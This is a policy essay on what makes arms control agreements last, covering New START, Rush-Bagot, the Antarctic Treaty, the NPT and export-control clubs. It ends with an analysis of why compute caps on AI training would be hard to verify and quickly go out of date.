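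The arms control record fits well with the idea that states leave when their preferences drift. It is harder to tell whether one state's exit prompts others. The five countries that left the landmine ban in 2025 and 2026 did so almost together, but all five border Russia and may have been reacting to the same threat rather than to each other. Leaving an international organisation also differs from leaving an arms limit, because the member gives up a vote and some services and rarely gains a weapon.

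Neither of these studies shows how much a longer notice period or a stricter clause would have changed the rate of exit. The research on clauses therefore provides little evidence about exits, and vice versa. A dataset that combined the two would be more useful than another study of either.

### Destroying weapons or binding governments

Rodgers and Williams approach the dilemma through irreversibility, by which they mean how far an agreement limits a state's capacity to rearm. Each side wants its rival's cuts to be hard to reverse and its own to be easy to reverse in case the world changes. They call this the irreversibility paradox and compare six cases:

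- the Biological Weapons Convention
- the INF Treaty
- New START
- the Iran nuclear deal
- the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, parallel pledges in 1991 to withdraw many short-range nuclear weapons
- the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement, under which the United States and Russia were each to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium

They conclude that more flexible agreements last longer, but their six cases support this only weakly. By their own account, only the Biological Weapons Convention is still operating relatively successfully. It has the same withdrawal clause as the INF Treaty and New START, neither of which is still in force, so the clause can't explain the difference. The Iran deal was flexible enough for an American president to abandon it after three years, and the 1991 pledges, which had no legal force, didn't stop Russia from expanding its short-range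 arsenal in the 2000s. Their evidence better supports a narrower claim, that flexible agreements are easier to reach.

Destroying weapons can give a treaty effects that outlast it, since the treaty's end doesn't bring a scrapped missile back. How much this helps depends on how quickly a state can build a replacement and whether it wants one. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed every missile the INF Treaty covered, yet in August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile of the banned range, adapted from a naval missile that the treaty did not cover. The tens of thousands of tanks and guns that European armies scrapped under the CFE Treaty would have been slow and expensive to replace.

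The plutonium agreement covered enough material for about 17,000 weapons. Russia and the United States each planned to burn their share as reactor fuel, but the American fuel plant ran far over budget, and the Obama administration proposed diluting and burying the American share instead. Russia objected that someone could dig it up. Russia suspended the agreement in 2016, but its conditions for resuming included an end to American sanctions, which suggests that the quarrel was mostly about issues other than plutonium.

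Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, told Rodgers and Williams that limits on plutonium have held because neither country needs more of it. If he is right, destruction and legal permanence both matter less than demand. Destruction still gives the other side time, because a state that wants to rearm has to spend months or years rebuilding, and its rivals can usually see it doing so.

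### From START I to New START

The long-range nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow mostly limited deployed forces. The United States could put many of the warheads it removed into storage, so the restraint depended heavily on the legal limits, which had end dates.

START I took effect in December 1994 with a fifteen-year term. In 2002 Bush and Putin added the Moscow Treaty (SORT), which required each side to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads by 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire. New START replaced it in February 2011. The Moscow Treaty had no verification provisions of its own and relied on START I's, which were due to expire in December 2009.

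START I's approaching expiration put pressure on the negotiators of its successor, New START. The Obama and Medvedev governments both wanted a treaty and had START I as a model, but they still missed the deadline by four months. *The 700 Club* (Lewis 2026) reports that in late 2009 the White House proposed a short political pledge not to build beyond the old limits in the meantime. Moscow refused, partly because only a ratified treaty could admit foreign inspectors. Inspections stopped for more than a year, until New START took effect in February 2011.

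New START had a ten-year term and could be extended once, by up to five years. Policymakers expected a new agreement to replace it, as had happened before (Albertson 2025, *Life After New START*). That was already in doubt by 2020. Trump's first administration and the Russian government discussed a one-year extension tied to a freeze on all warheads, but never agreed on how to verify the freeze. Biden took office sixteen days before the treaty was due to expire and extended it two days before the deadline.

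Verification under New START stopped well before the treaty lost its legal force. Inspections ended in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, complaining that its inspectors couldn't get visas and flights, and in February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation. Drozdenko (2026), in *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*, interprets the suspension as an attempt to discourage American aid to Ukraine. Russia could have withdrawn on three months' notice, but that would also have freed the United States from the treaty's limits. Suspension let Russia withhold inspections and data while the American limits stayed in place.

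### The offer of voluntary limits

On 22 September 2025 Putin proposed that both sides keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired. Trump first called this a "good idea", but his government never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). The Kremlin confirmed reports that the two sides had discussed a six-month informal understanding in Abu Dhabi, but American officials did not. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Trump said he wanted a new and better one. Six days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

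American officials objected to the treaty's coverage. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said Russia's lead in tactical nuclear weapons, which New START didn't limit, put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". PBS reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said real arms control had to include China, but China declined to take part. CISAC's *What comes after New START?* points out that Trump pursued both aims in his first term without achieving either.

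The day after the expiry, the Kremlin said the two sides had agreed to start new talks quickly (Isachenkov and Keaten, 2026). By October, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, saw no basis yet for resuming a dialogue (Vedomosti, *Рябков*, 2026). The three-way dialogue that Trump, Xi and Putin announced in November has no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

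Lewis proposes filling the gap with pledges by the United States, Russia and China to stay at or below New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. In the last figures the United States and Russia exchanged, from September 2022, the United States had 659 and Russia 540. Lewis estimates that China has about 492, or would have 642 if it filled all its silos. No country would have to dismantle anything, and they could check one another's numbers by satellite. Like the 1972 launcher freeze, the plan would leave warheads uncapped, a weakness Lewis acknowledges. He intends it to allow time for talks.

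Voluntary limits can't replace the treaty's inspections. Albertson explains that without a binding agreement, Russia's secrecy laws would prevent it from handing over classified data, and the United States wouldn't host Russian military inspectors. He doubts that a voluntary pledge would last, because Russia would be tempted to threaten to break it whenever it wanted Washington's attention. Neither government has announced that it is exceeding the limits, but no outsider can check the warhead numbers.

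### Did the fixed term end New START?

New START could not be extended a second time, so by 2026 even two willing governments would have needed a new legal agreement to keep it in force. In that sense the fixed term forced the end. But the two presidents could have promised to keep to its limits without a treaty. Putin offered to do so, and Trump didn't take up the offer. Inspections, which did need a treaty, had stopped almost six years earlier.

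It is harder to say what would have happened if New START had had no end date. Trump had already left the INF and Open Skies treaties, neither of which had one. But he spent more than a year of his second term inside New START without withdrawing, though he could have left on three months' notice. That is weak evidence that he would have stayed in an unlimited treaty, because a government has little reason to accept the political damage of leaving a treaty that will soon expire. Albertson made this argument in early 2025, when some legislators wanted the United States to withdraw at once. He thought an early withdrawal would let Russia and China blame Washington and would gain the United States almost nothing, since expanding the deployed force would take longer than the treaty had left.

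A fixed term can thus protect an agreement in its last years, because its opponents can wait for it to expire instead of withdrawing. Neither side then gets much blame when it ends. Based on the record, I think an unlimited New START could have survived past 2026 for as long as no president decided to leave, but with no inspections and only numerical limits that both sides said they were keeping.

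The Senate might also never have approved a permanent treaty, because New START passed with only six votes to spare, even after Obama promised money for the arsenal. A term like the Washington treaty's, which ran on until somebody gave notice, might have been easier to sell, because either side could already leave New START on three months' notice. It would have required an American president to end the limits by a public act, as Bush did with the ABM Treaty, whereas Trump only had to leave an offer unanswered.

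## Why have some agreements lasted for half a century or more?

The Rush-Bagot Agreement, which limits warships on the Great Lakes, has been in force since 1817, the Antarctic Treaty since 1961 and the NPT since 1970. New START, by contrast, lasted fifteen years. Nobody has a well-tested theory of why the first three have lasted while other agreements ended. Kühn (2022), who examines what a stable move to zero nuclear weapons would require, notes that researchers know little about what makes arms control institutions resilient.

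Some agreements may have lasted because the parties had little reason to defect, because powerful states deterred defection, or because the agreement created interests and habits that made staying the default. If the parties have no use for the weapon, the agreement should fail when the weapon becomes useful. If it depends on enforcement, it should fail when the enforcers lose interest or fall out with each other. Habits and vested interests might preserve an agreement in either case, at least for a while.

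### Warships on the Great Lakes

When the War of 1812 ended, Britain had a warship with more than 100 guns on Lake Ontario, and both sides were building more. Rapids on the St Lawrence River kept these ships from reaching the ocean, so they were useful only in another war on the lakes. In April 1817 Charles Bagot, the British minister in Washington, and Richard Rush, the acting US secretary of state, exchanged two short letters that ended the naval race. Each side could keep one armed vessel on Lake Ontario, one on Lake Champlain and two on the upper lakes. No vessel could exceed 100 tons or carry more than one eighteen-pound cannon. Either side could leave on six months' notice, and neither had the right to inspect the other.

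Britain and the United States were not yet friends. The letters didn't restrict forts, and both countries kept building them along the border for decades. Each also broke the naval limits at times. Britain put extra armed vessels on the lakes during the Canadian rebellions of 1837–38, and in the 1840s the United States launched an iron warship several times the permitted size.

The Rush-Bagot agreement came closest to ending during the American Civil War. In 1864 Confederate agents based in Canada seized a steamer on Lake Erie and raided a town in Vermont, and the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave, as the Naval Marine Archive's *Rush-Bagot Agreement* records. But the Canadian authorities acted against the raiders, the Confederacy was close to defeat, and in March 1865 the United States decided to stay. When Britain asked for confirmation, Secretary of State William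 Seward agreed in *Mr. Seward to Sir F. Bruce* that the agreement would continue unless one side gave fresh notice. This is one of the clearest cases of a notice period saving an agreement, because the emergency ended before the exit took effect.

Later governments adapted the 1817 agreement without rewriting it. The *Monthly Catalog* of US government publications lists four exchanges of notes between 1939 and 1946 on how to interpret it. In 1940 the two sides settled how shipyards on the lakes could arm vessels bound for the ocean, and in 1942, with both countries at war, they let such vessels leave ready for combat. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Coast Guard wanted to mount machine guns on its boats. In the *Department of State letter to the U.S. Coast Guard*, the State Department agreed that the 1817 terms didn't forbid this, but refused to let the Coast Guard proceed without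 notifying and consulting Canada. It observed that both countries had tolerated deviations and documented each one in notes that upheld the agreement's "spirit".

Low stakes explain much of this record, since lake warships had little value once neither side had many. They don't explain why officials in the early 2000s were still consulting each other about a limit on eighteen-pound cannon. By then the agreement served mainly as a routine for handling small border problems, which fits the third explanation, habit. Eugene Rostow, Reagan's arms control director, told the Senate in 1981 that the agreement was "rather dull" and that this was the best evidence of its success, as History News Network recounts. He thought it had encouraged restraint in the crises of the nineteenth century. He also linked it to a general political understanding about the limits of rivalry, which the superpowers lacked.

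### Antarctica

Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlap. In 1952 Argentine sailors fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party trying to land at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims but reserved the right to make them later.

Twelve states, including both superpowers, signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. It bans military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests, nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste on the continent, though soldiers may still go there to support research. Under its most important article, nothing a state does while the treaty is in force strengthens or weakens its territorial claim, and no state may make a new one. This removed the main reason for putting troops there, because occupying land no longer strengthened a state's claim to it.

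Any of the states that run the Antarctic Treaty, known as consultative parties, may send observers to any station at any time. Miars and colleagues nevertheless gave the treaty only 17 out of 100 for verification, since no independent body checks compliance and nothing triggers a visit automatically. The treaty has no ordinary withdrawal clause, so a party can leave only through a slow procedure that starts with an amendment the others fail to ratify.

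The Antarctic Treaty survived the 1982 war between Argentina and Britain over the Falkland Islands, which lie just north of the treaty area. Neither country extended the fighting to Antarctica, and that June both attended a meeting of treaty members in New Zealand.

Commercial interest in mining was a bigger threat to the Antarctic Treaty than war. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, members negotiated rules that would have allowed mining, and adopted them in 1988. Australia and France then refused to ratify them, and in 1991 the members signed a protocol in Madrid that bans mining instead. The ban has no end date, but from 2048 any consultative party can call a conference to review it. Like the protocol, the members' rules on seals and fisheries are in separate agreements that leave the 1959 text unchanged.

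The Antarctic Treaty is the best case for the idea that agreements last when nobody wants to break them. Antarctica has had little military value, and mining there would cost far more than mining elsewhere. If either changed, the freeze on territorial claims would come under much more strain than it ever has.

### The nuclear bargain

Giving up nuclear weapons is a much larger sacrifice. In 1960 John F. Kennedy predicted that some twenty nations would have nuclear weapons by the mid-1970s, but only eight had them in 2005 (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Nine have them today.

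The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states that had tested a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise not to help others get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire them. Many governments thought this unfair. According to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*, Argentina called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed". Only 64 states belonged in 1970, and France and China stayed out until 1992.

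The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the promise through safeguards, which work much like a financial audit. A state declares all its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements, using seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. They aim to notice if a bomb's worth goes missing, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For material that could go straight into a weapon, they aim to notice within about a month. Coe and Vaynman describe the purpose as catching a cheat before the attempt succeeds.

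An audit of declared material can't find an undeclared plant. Iraq was a member in good standing of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until the 1991 Gulf War, and inspectors regularly visited its declared sites and reported nothing wrong. After the war they found a large secret enrichment programme, part of it at a complex they had been visiting.

The agency's members responded by confirming its right to demand access to suspicious undeclared sites, and in 1997 they approved the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must report much more, including its research and its manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors may visit undeclared places, often on 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium. The protocol is voluntary, and about 140 states have brought it into force. Iran signed it in 2003, never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021.

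The NPT began with a term of 25 years, partly because countries such as Italy and West Germany didn't want to give up the bomb permanently. Under the treaty, a conference would then decide, by a majority of the members, whether to extend it indefinitely or for further fixed periods. In May 1995 the members made it permanent without a vote. No parliament had to ratify the result, because every member had accepted this procedure on joining. New START allowed only one such extension, of five years.

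*A subtle call to greatness*, a study of the 1995 decision to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, attributes the extension to American power. During the Cold War, a state that resisted superpower pressure could sometimes play one side against the other. After 1991 it couldn't, and the United States was able to make permanent a treaty that many members considered unjust. Washington also had to accept a commitment to conclude a nuclear test ban and a resolution calling for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, which Arab states had demanded because Israel was outside the treaty. The test ban has never taken effect, and the zone has not been created.

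### Enforcement by the great powers

One older view of the NPT is that it is a grand bargain, which states join because they would rather live among neighbours without nuclear weapons. A rival view is that it is a cartel, which the nuclear powers use to stop other states from getting the bomb. Coe and Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) combines the two in a formal model. In the model, some states want the bomb whatever their neighbours do, so the superpowers have to coerce them, but they can manage this only if most states comply willingly.

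An invented example shows why both parts are necessary. Suppose each superpower values a world without further nuclear spread at 50, and forcing one determined state to comply requires a sacrifice of 20.

| Determined states | Total cost | One superpower pays alone | Both split the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | Worth it | Worth it (20 each) |
| 4 | 80 | Not worth it | Worth it (40 each) |
| 6 | 120 | Not worth it | Not worth it (60 each) |

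Sharing the burden is only part of the reason to cooperate. If one superpower punished a state for seeking the bomb, the other could offer that state protection and gain an ally. According to Coe and Vaynman, the superpowers stopped competing in this way after learning that nuclear weapons made allies harder to manage, as Washington had found with France and Moscow with China. Coe and Vaynman also assembled data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply, and found support for their model's predictions.

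In 1977, a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert, and Moscow told Washington. Pressure from the Soviet Union, the United States and France stopped the test. South Africa built six bombs anyway, but later dismantled them and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts the explanation for why the superpowers cooperated. Writing in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), he argues that Moscow worried more about West Germany than about China, and that the superpowers sought stability mainly because each could now destroy the other. If Nuti is right, their cooperation depended on a nuclear stalemate that has no clear equivalent in most technologies, so the lesson may not apply to them.

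Enforcement was also selective. The United States eased its pressure on Pakistan after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, because it needed Pakistan's help. Harold Brown, then defence secretary, said that the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme, but that "we will now set that aside for the time being".

The United States has offered its allies protection as well as threats. It promises to defend NATO members, Japan, South Korea and others, if necessary with its own nuclear weapons, so they have less need for their own. South Korea has received both. In the 1970s it gave up trying to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium after Washington threatened the relationship. In 2023, when many South Koreans wanted a national bomb, Washington promised to consult Seoul more closely on nuclear planning, and Seoul reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT.

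The effect of a guarantee is hard to separate from the effects of what surrounds it. Hal Brands, another reviewer in the same forum, wonders how much the promise restrained West Germany and South Korea and how much the American troops stationed there did. Bell and colleagues (2023) point out that guarantees can also backfire, because an alliance that reassures a member may give its enemies a reason to want the bomb. They think the foundations of American non-proliferation policy are eroding. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) makes a similar argument about cooperation between the United States, Russia and China.

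### How much did the treaty change?

The NPT's long membership list could mean that the treaty restrains its members, or that it mostly attracts states that never wanted the bomb. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that six of thirteen statistical studies linked the treaty to less proliferation. The other seven found mixed results or no significant link.

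In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for the possibility that countries join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because they already have little interest in nuclear weapons. They used each country's observable characteristics to estimate how likely it was to ratify the treaty in each year. They then matched members with similar non-members and compared how often each group pursued nuclear weapons. The estimated annual probability was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

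Matching can account only for what researchers can measure, and governments that want the bomb hide the fact. Suppose the treaty had no effect, and that states that secretly want the bomb have a 12% chance of pursuing it each year, while other states have a 1% chance. To produce the gap Fuhrmann and Lupu found, about half the non-members but only about one in eighty members would have to secretly want the bomb, even though the two groups look alike on everything measured. A difference that large seems unlikely. Their tests also suggest that hidden factors would have to be large to reverse the result. But nuclear programmes are secret and there have been few of them, so recoding a handful of cases could still change the size of the effect.

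Both this estimate and Coe and Vaynman's model imply that the treaty prevented a good deal of proliferation. Neither shows that the treaty did so by itself, since states that joined also faced inspectors and sanctions, and often had an ally with influence over them.

### North Korea's exit

CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that only one country, North Korea, has withdrawn from the treaty. North Korea joined in 1985 but didn't let inspectors start work until 1992. The inspectors soon found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded access to two undeclared sites, North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, then suspended the notice one day before it took effect.

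In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. It tested a bomb in 2006.

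The other members have never agreed on whether that withdrawal was valid. At their meetings, the chair has held on to North Korea's nameplate rather than rule on the question. The CSIS article says that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. This is true in that North Korea tested its first bomb after leaving, but the country probably began collecting plutonium while it was still a member.

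North Korea's exit didn't set off others, although its neighbours had the most reason to follow. Kaplow (2014) proposes that members judge what an agreement will do for them by its track record, so one failure should make other members more likely to break their promises. The United States had promised to defend Japan and South Korea, which probably mattered more to them than the treaty's record.

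Great-power enforcement has weakened since then. China and Russia voted for UN sanctions on North Korea between 2006 and 2017, but in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored the sanctions.

### The 2026 conference and Iran

Members hold a conference roughly every five years to review the NPT. The New York conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as the previous two had. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), an important obstacle was a draft sentence declaring that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats said the United States insisted on language faulting Iran, while Iran rejected it and wanted the text to condemn the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Russia blocked the 2022 document over references to its occupation of a Ukrainian power plant, and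 the United States blocked the 2015 document over the Middle East zone promised in 1995.

Do Hung Viet, president of the 11th NPT Review Conference, called a third consecutive failure "disastrous for this regime". Russia's foreign ministry said it was no tragedy, RIA Novosti reported. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) thinks the lesson is that these conferences shouldn't focus on regional disputes, even if they can't ignore them. The longer record supports a calmer view than Viet's. Only four of the eleven conferences, those of 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010, have agreed on a final document reviewing the treaty, and membership grew through most of the failures, although there had never before been three in a row.

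Iran is now the state most likely to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 20 September 2026 a member of its parliament, Hossein Ali Haji-Deligani, proposed an urgent bill to withdraw, arguing after two rounds of attacks that membership had only harmed Iran. John (2026) reported in *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty* that other legislators also wanted to speed it through. By 23 November several bills were ready, and Ebrahim Azizi, head of the parliament's security committee, said that passing one needed only a decision from Iran's top leadership, according to the Israeli news site NEWSru. The foreign ministry's spokesman said the treaty still applied to Iran as long as it was a member.

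Another Iranian legislator, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, said that senior officials had given instructions not to leave the NPT, the Egyptian newspaper Veto reported. He argued that Iran should wait to withdraw until it has a weapon, because announcing an exit, or even debating one in parliament, could bring it new harm. A state that leaves before it has a bomb alerts its enemies that it may be planning to build one, and the treaty's three-month notice period gives them time to act. The CSIS article on the statistics describes the same trap, in which a government that regrets an earlier promise stays in because leaving would be so visible.

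This helps explain why so few states have left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it also means the treaty can last without its members fully complying. Iran, for example, is still a member but keeps inspectors out of its bombed sites.

### The export-control clubs

Export-control clubs restrain the sellers of a technology rather than the states that want it. From 1950 the United States and its allies ran the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which kept sensitive goods from the Soviet bloc. Any member could veto another's sale of a listed item. Companies still cheated. In the 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg supplied machine tools and controls that the Soviet Union used to make quieter submarine propellers.

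CoCom closed in March 1994 because its target no longer existed. Members kept their national controls and in 1996 joined Russia and several former Soviet allies in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which now has 42 members and covers conventional arms and dual-use technology. By the definition used here, CoCom didn't collapse, since it had largely met its purpose and had a successor. But Wassenaar is much weaker than CoCom was. Its members agree on common lists and tell one another about some of their sales and refusals, but each government decides for itself what to license.

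The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The group published its first guidelines in 1978 and didn't hold another full meeting until 1991. A dataset would count it as operating continuously for half a century, though it hardly functioned for a quarter of that time. The discovery of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme led members to revive the group. In 1992 they agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear activities. They also agreed to control exports of dual-use equipment.

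Informal bodies like these are hard to end. They rest on political understandings, so they need no ratification and have no expiry date. They decide by consensus, so no member has to accept a rule it opposes, and members that stay keep their veto and their access to the others' information. A government that dislikes a guideline can interpret it loosely, which is easier than leaving.

Consensus also makes it hard to add new controls. If each of Wassenaar's 42 members had an independent 2% chance of objecting to a proposed control, 57% of proposals would fail. In practice, the obstacle is more often a single determined government. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has blocked many additions to the lists. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands have imposed their own controls on advanced chip-making equipment instead, and several countries have done the same for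 quantum computers.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has bent its rules for important countries. In 2008, under American pressure, it exempted India from the safeguards condition although India had never joined the NPT. China went on building reactors for Pakistan, claiming that an older deal covered them. Supplier clubs still restrain ordinary trade, because governments copy their control lists into national law and companies need licences to export listed goods, but they do much less to restrain a member with a strong reason to sell.

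### What the survivors share

None of these agreements requires members to give up a weapon they urgently need against another member without providing a substitute. Warships on the Great Lakes and bases in Antarctica were worth little, and American allies without nuclear weapons could rely on those of the United States. By contrast, the ABM, INF and New START treaties limited weapons that two rivals held against each other. The lasting agreements also adapted to new circumstances through exchanges of notes, separate protocols and revised lists, without reopening the main text. The Montreal Protocol's built-in adjustments serve the same purpose.

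These features can't be sufficient, because short-lived agreements had them too. The ban on bombing from balloons also required little of the great powers when they accepted it in 1899, and the parties to the Washington naval limits extended them by a separate treaty in 1930. Studying only the agreements that lasted makes any trait they share seem more protective than it is. These agreements are more useful for disproving rules, since one counterexample is enough.

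| Simple rule | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Easy exit makes for a short life | Rush-Bagot has lasted 209 years with six months' notice |
| A limit can't survive war between its parties | Argentina and Britain both stayed in the Antarctic Treaty in 1982 |
| An agreement needs verification to last | The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Biological Weapons Convention have none |
| Repeated failure to agree means collapse is near | Most NPT review conferences have produced no final document |
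| States won't accept permanent inequality | The NPT has divided its members into two classes since 1970 |

The naval treaties seemed to support the last rule, since Japan left them over a ratio of three to five. West Germany accepted a much more unequal limit under the NPT, which allowed it no nuclear weapons, and ratified in 1975. It had an American security guarantee and American troops on its soil, while Japan in the 1930s had no ally protecting it and wanted to expand. An unequal limit seems to last when the weaker side can get its security elsewhere. Japan ratified the NPT in 1976, when it also had an American guarantee.

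## Which features of AI make limits harder or easier to keep?

None of the longest-lived agreements made its members give up a weapon they urgently needed against one another. Limits on artificial intelligence would be harder to keep in this respect, because some leaders expect AI to decide which country dominates. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) recounts Vladimir Putin's prediction that the leading power in AI will eventually dominate the global order.

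Most plans for checking AI limits start from compute, the computing power used to train or run AI systems. Developers measure training compute in arithmetic operations. California's AI safety law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and an international cap could use the same measure.

### What outsiders can see

A training run of that size needs thousands of specialised chips and large amounts of electricity and cooling. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an August analysis in War on the Rocks, points out that data centres and their power supplies are visible and that the chips come from a concentrated supply chain. A large data centre, like a battleship under construction, is hard to hide. The spending is also hard to miss. According to Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost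 $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Software is much harder to detect than chips. A researcher can remember an algorithm and use it elsewhere, and a trained model is a file that anyone with enough chips can copy and run. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports that the comparison between chips and uranium is limited because chips emit no detectable radiation and nuclear technology has no equivalent to the release of a trained model.

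Outsiders can see the data centres but know little about what happens inside them. In December 2026, Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* gave Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the charts included unreleased models from August, September and November, and the November model scored well above Anthropic's best public one. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said the same day that outsiders generally overestimated how much compute its models took to train.

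### Telling permitted work from forbidden work

The same chips can be used to train a new model, answer customers' questions, run safety experiments or analyse intelligence. This makes permitted uses hard to tell from forbidden ones, and AI is also spreading through the economy and the armed forces. Technologies with both properties fall in Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone", where only one attempt in five produced an agreement.

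A cap on the size of training runs avoids part of this problem, because an inspector only has to count operations and doesn't need to know their purpose. But Daley notes that reasoning models can gain new abilities without a new training run, by using more compute when they answer. Pretraining loss has a similar gap. Kaplan explains that it doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A limit on either number would leave other ways to make models more capable, much as the 1972 launcher freeze didn't limit warheads.

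*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under the INF Treaty distinguished the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25. The two looked the same from outside but carried different warheads, so inspectors measured the neutrons they gave off. No comparable measurement shows what harm an AI model could do. Researchers are learning to read the internal workings of models, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods aren't yet mature enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

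### What inspectors would learn

In October 2026 METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access but kept the right to redact confidential information from the published account. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers.

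This was a voluntary inspection between two American organisations that both wanted it to work. An inspector from a rival state would cause more worry. Daley lists what a monitor might learn while checking the size of a training run, including how quickly a country can mobilise compute, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its research. This is the transparency-security trade-off from Coe and Vaynman's model, applied to commercial as well as military secrets.

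Daley mainly argues that the problems of AI verification make one another worse. A state that fears spying restricts what it shares, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement can use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better technology doesn't necessarily help, since software that is good at spotting a forbidden training run is also good at working out a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking records. States would also have to worry about what future systems could infer from data a rival had stored.

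He illustrates the political part with the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but both numbers were judgements about how much doubt a government would accept rather than scientific findings. The treaty the two sides signed that year left out underground tests.

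Daley suggests designing checks that reveal only whether a state is complying and that let the inspected state verify what inspectors collected and kept. He also suggests that the parties jointly test claims about possible evasion before their positions harden, so that opponents can't keep inventing new technical objections. He expects these measures to slow the cycle but not end it.

Each step of his argument is plausible, but there is no AI agreement to test it against. The INF talks offer some support, because neither side could accept unlimited inspections. The narrow check that replaced them relied on a physical difference between missiles, and AI may have no comparable physical difference to inspect.

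### How fast a compute cap goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations, through better algorithms, better data and better training methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly. They put 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 tests, and related each model's capability C to the number of operations F used in training:

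C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with more compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed to reach a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 10²⁶ operations to hold capability constant, and the computation needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year. The cap then has to fall sixfold each year too. After five years it has to be 7,776 (6⁵) times lower, at about 1.3 × 10²² operations.

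If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the original run needs about 32,000 chips for ninety days, and the equivalent run five years later needs four. The agreement's inspectors, who began by watching a few dozen giant buildings, would have to find individual computers.

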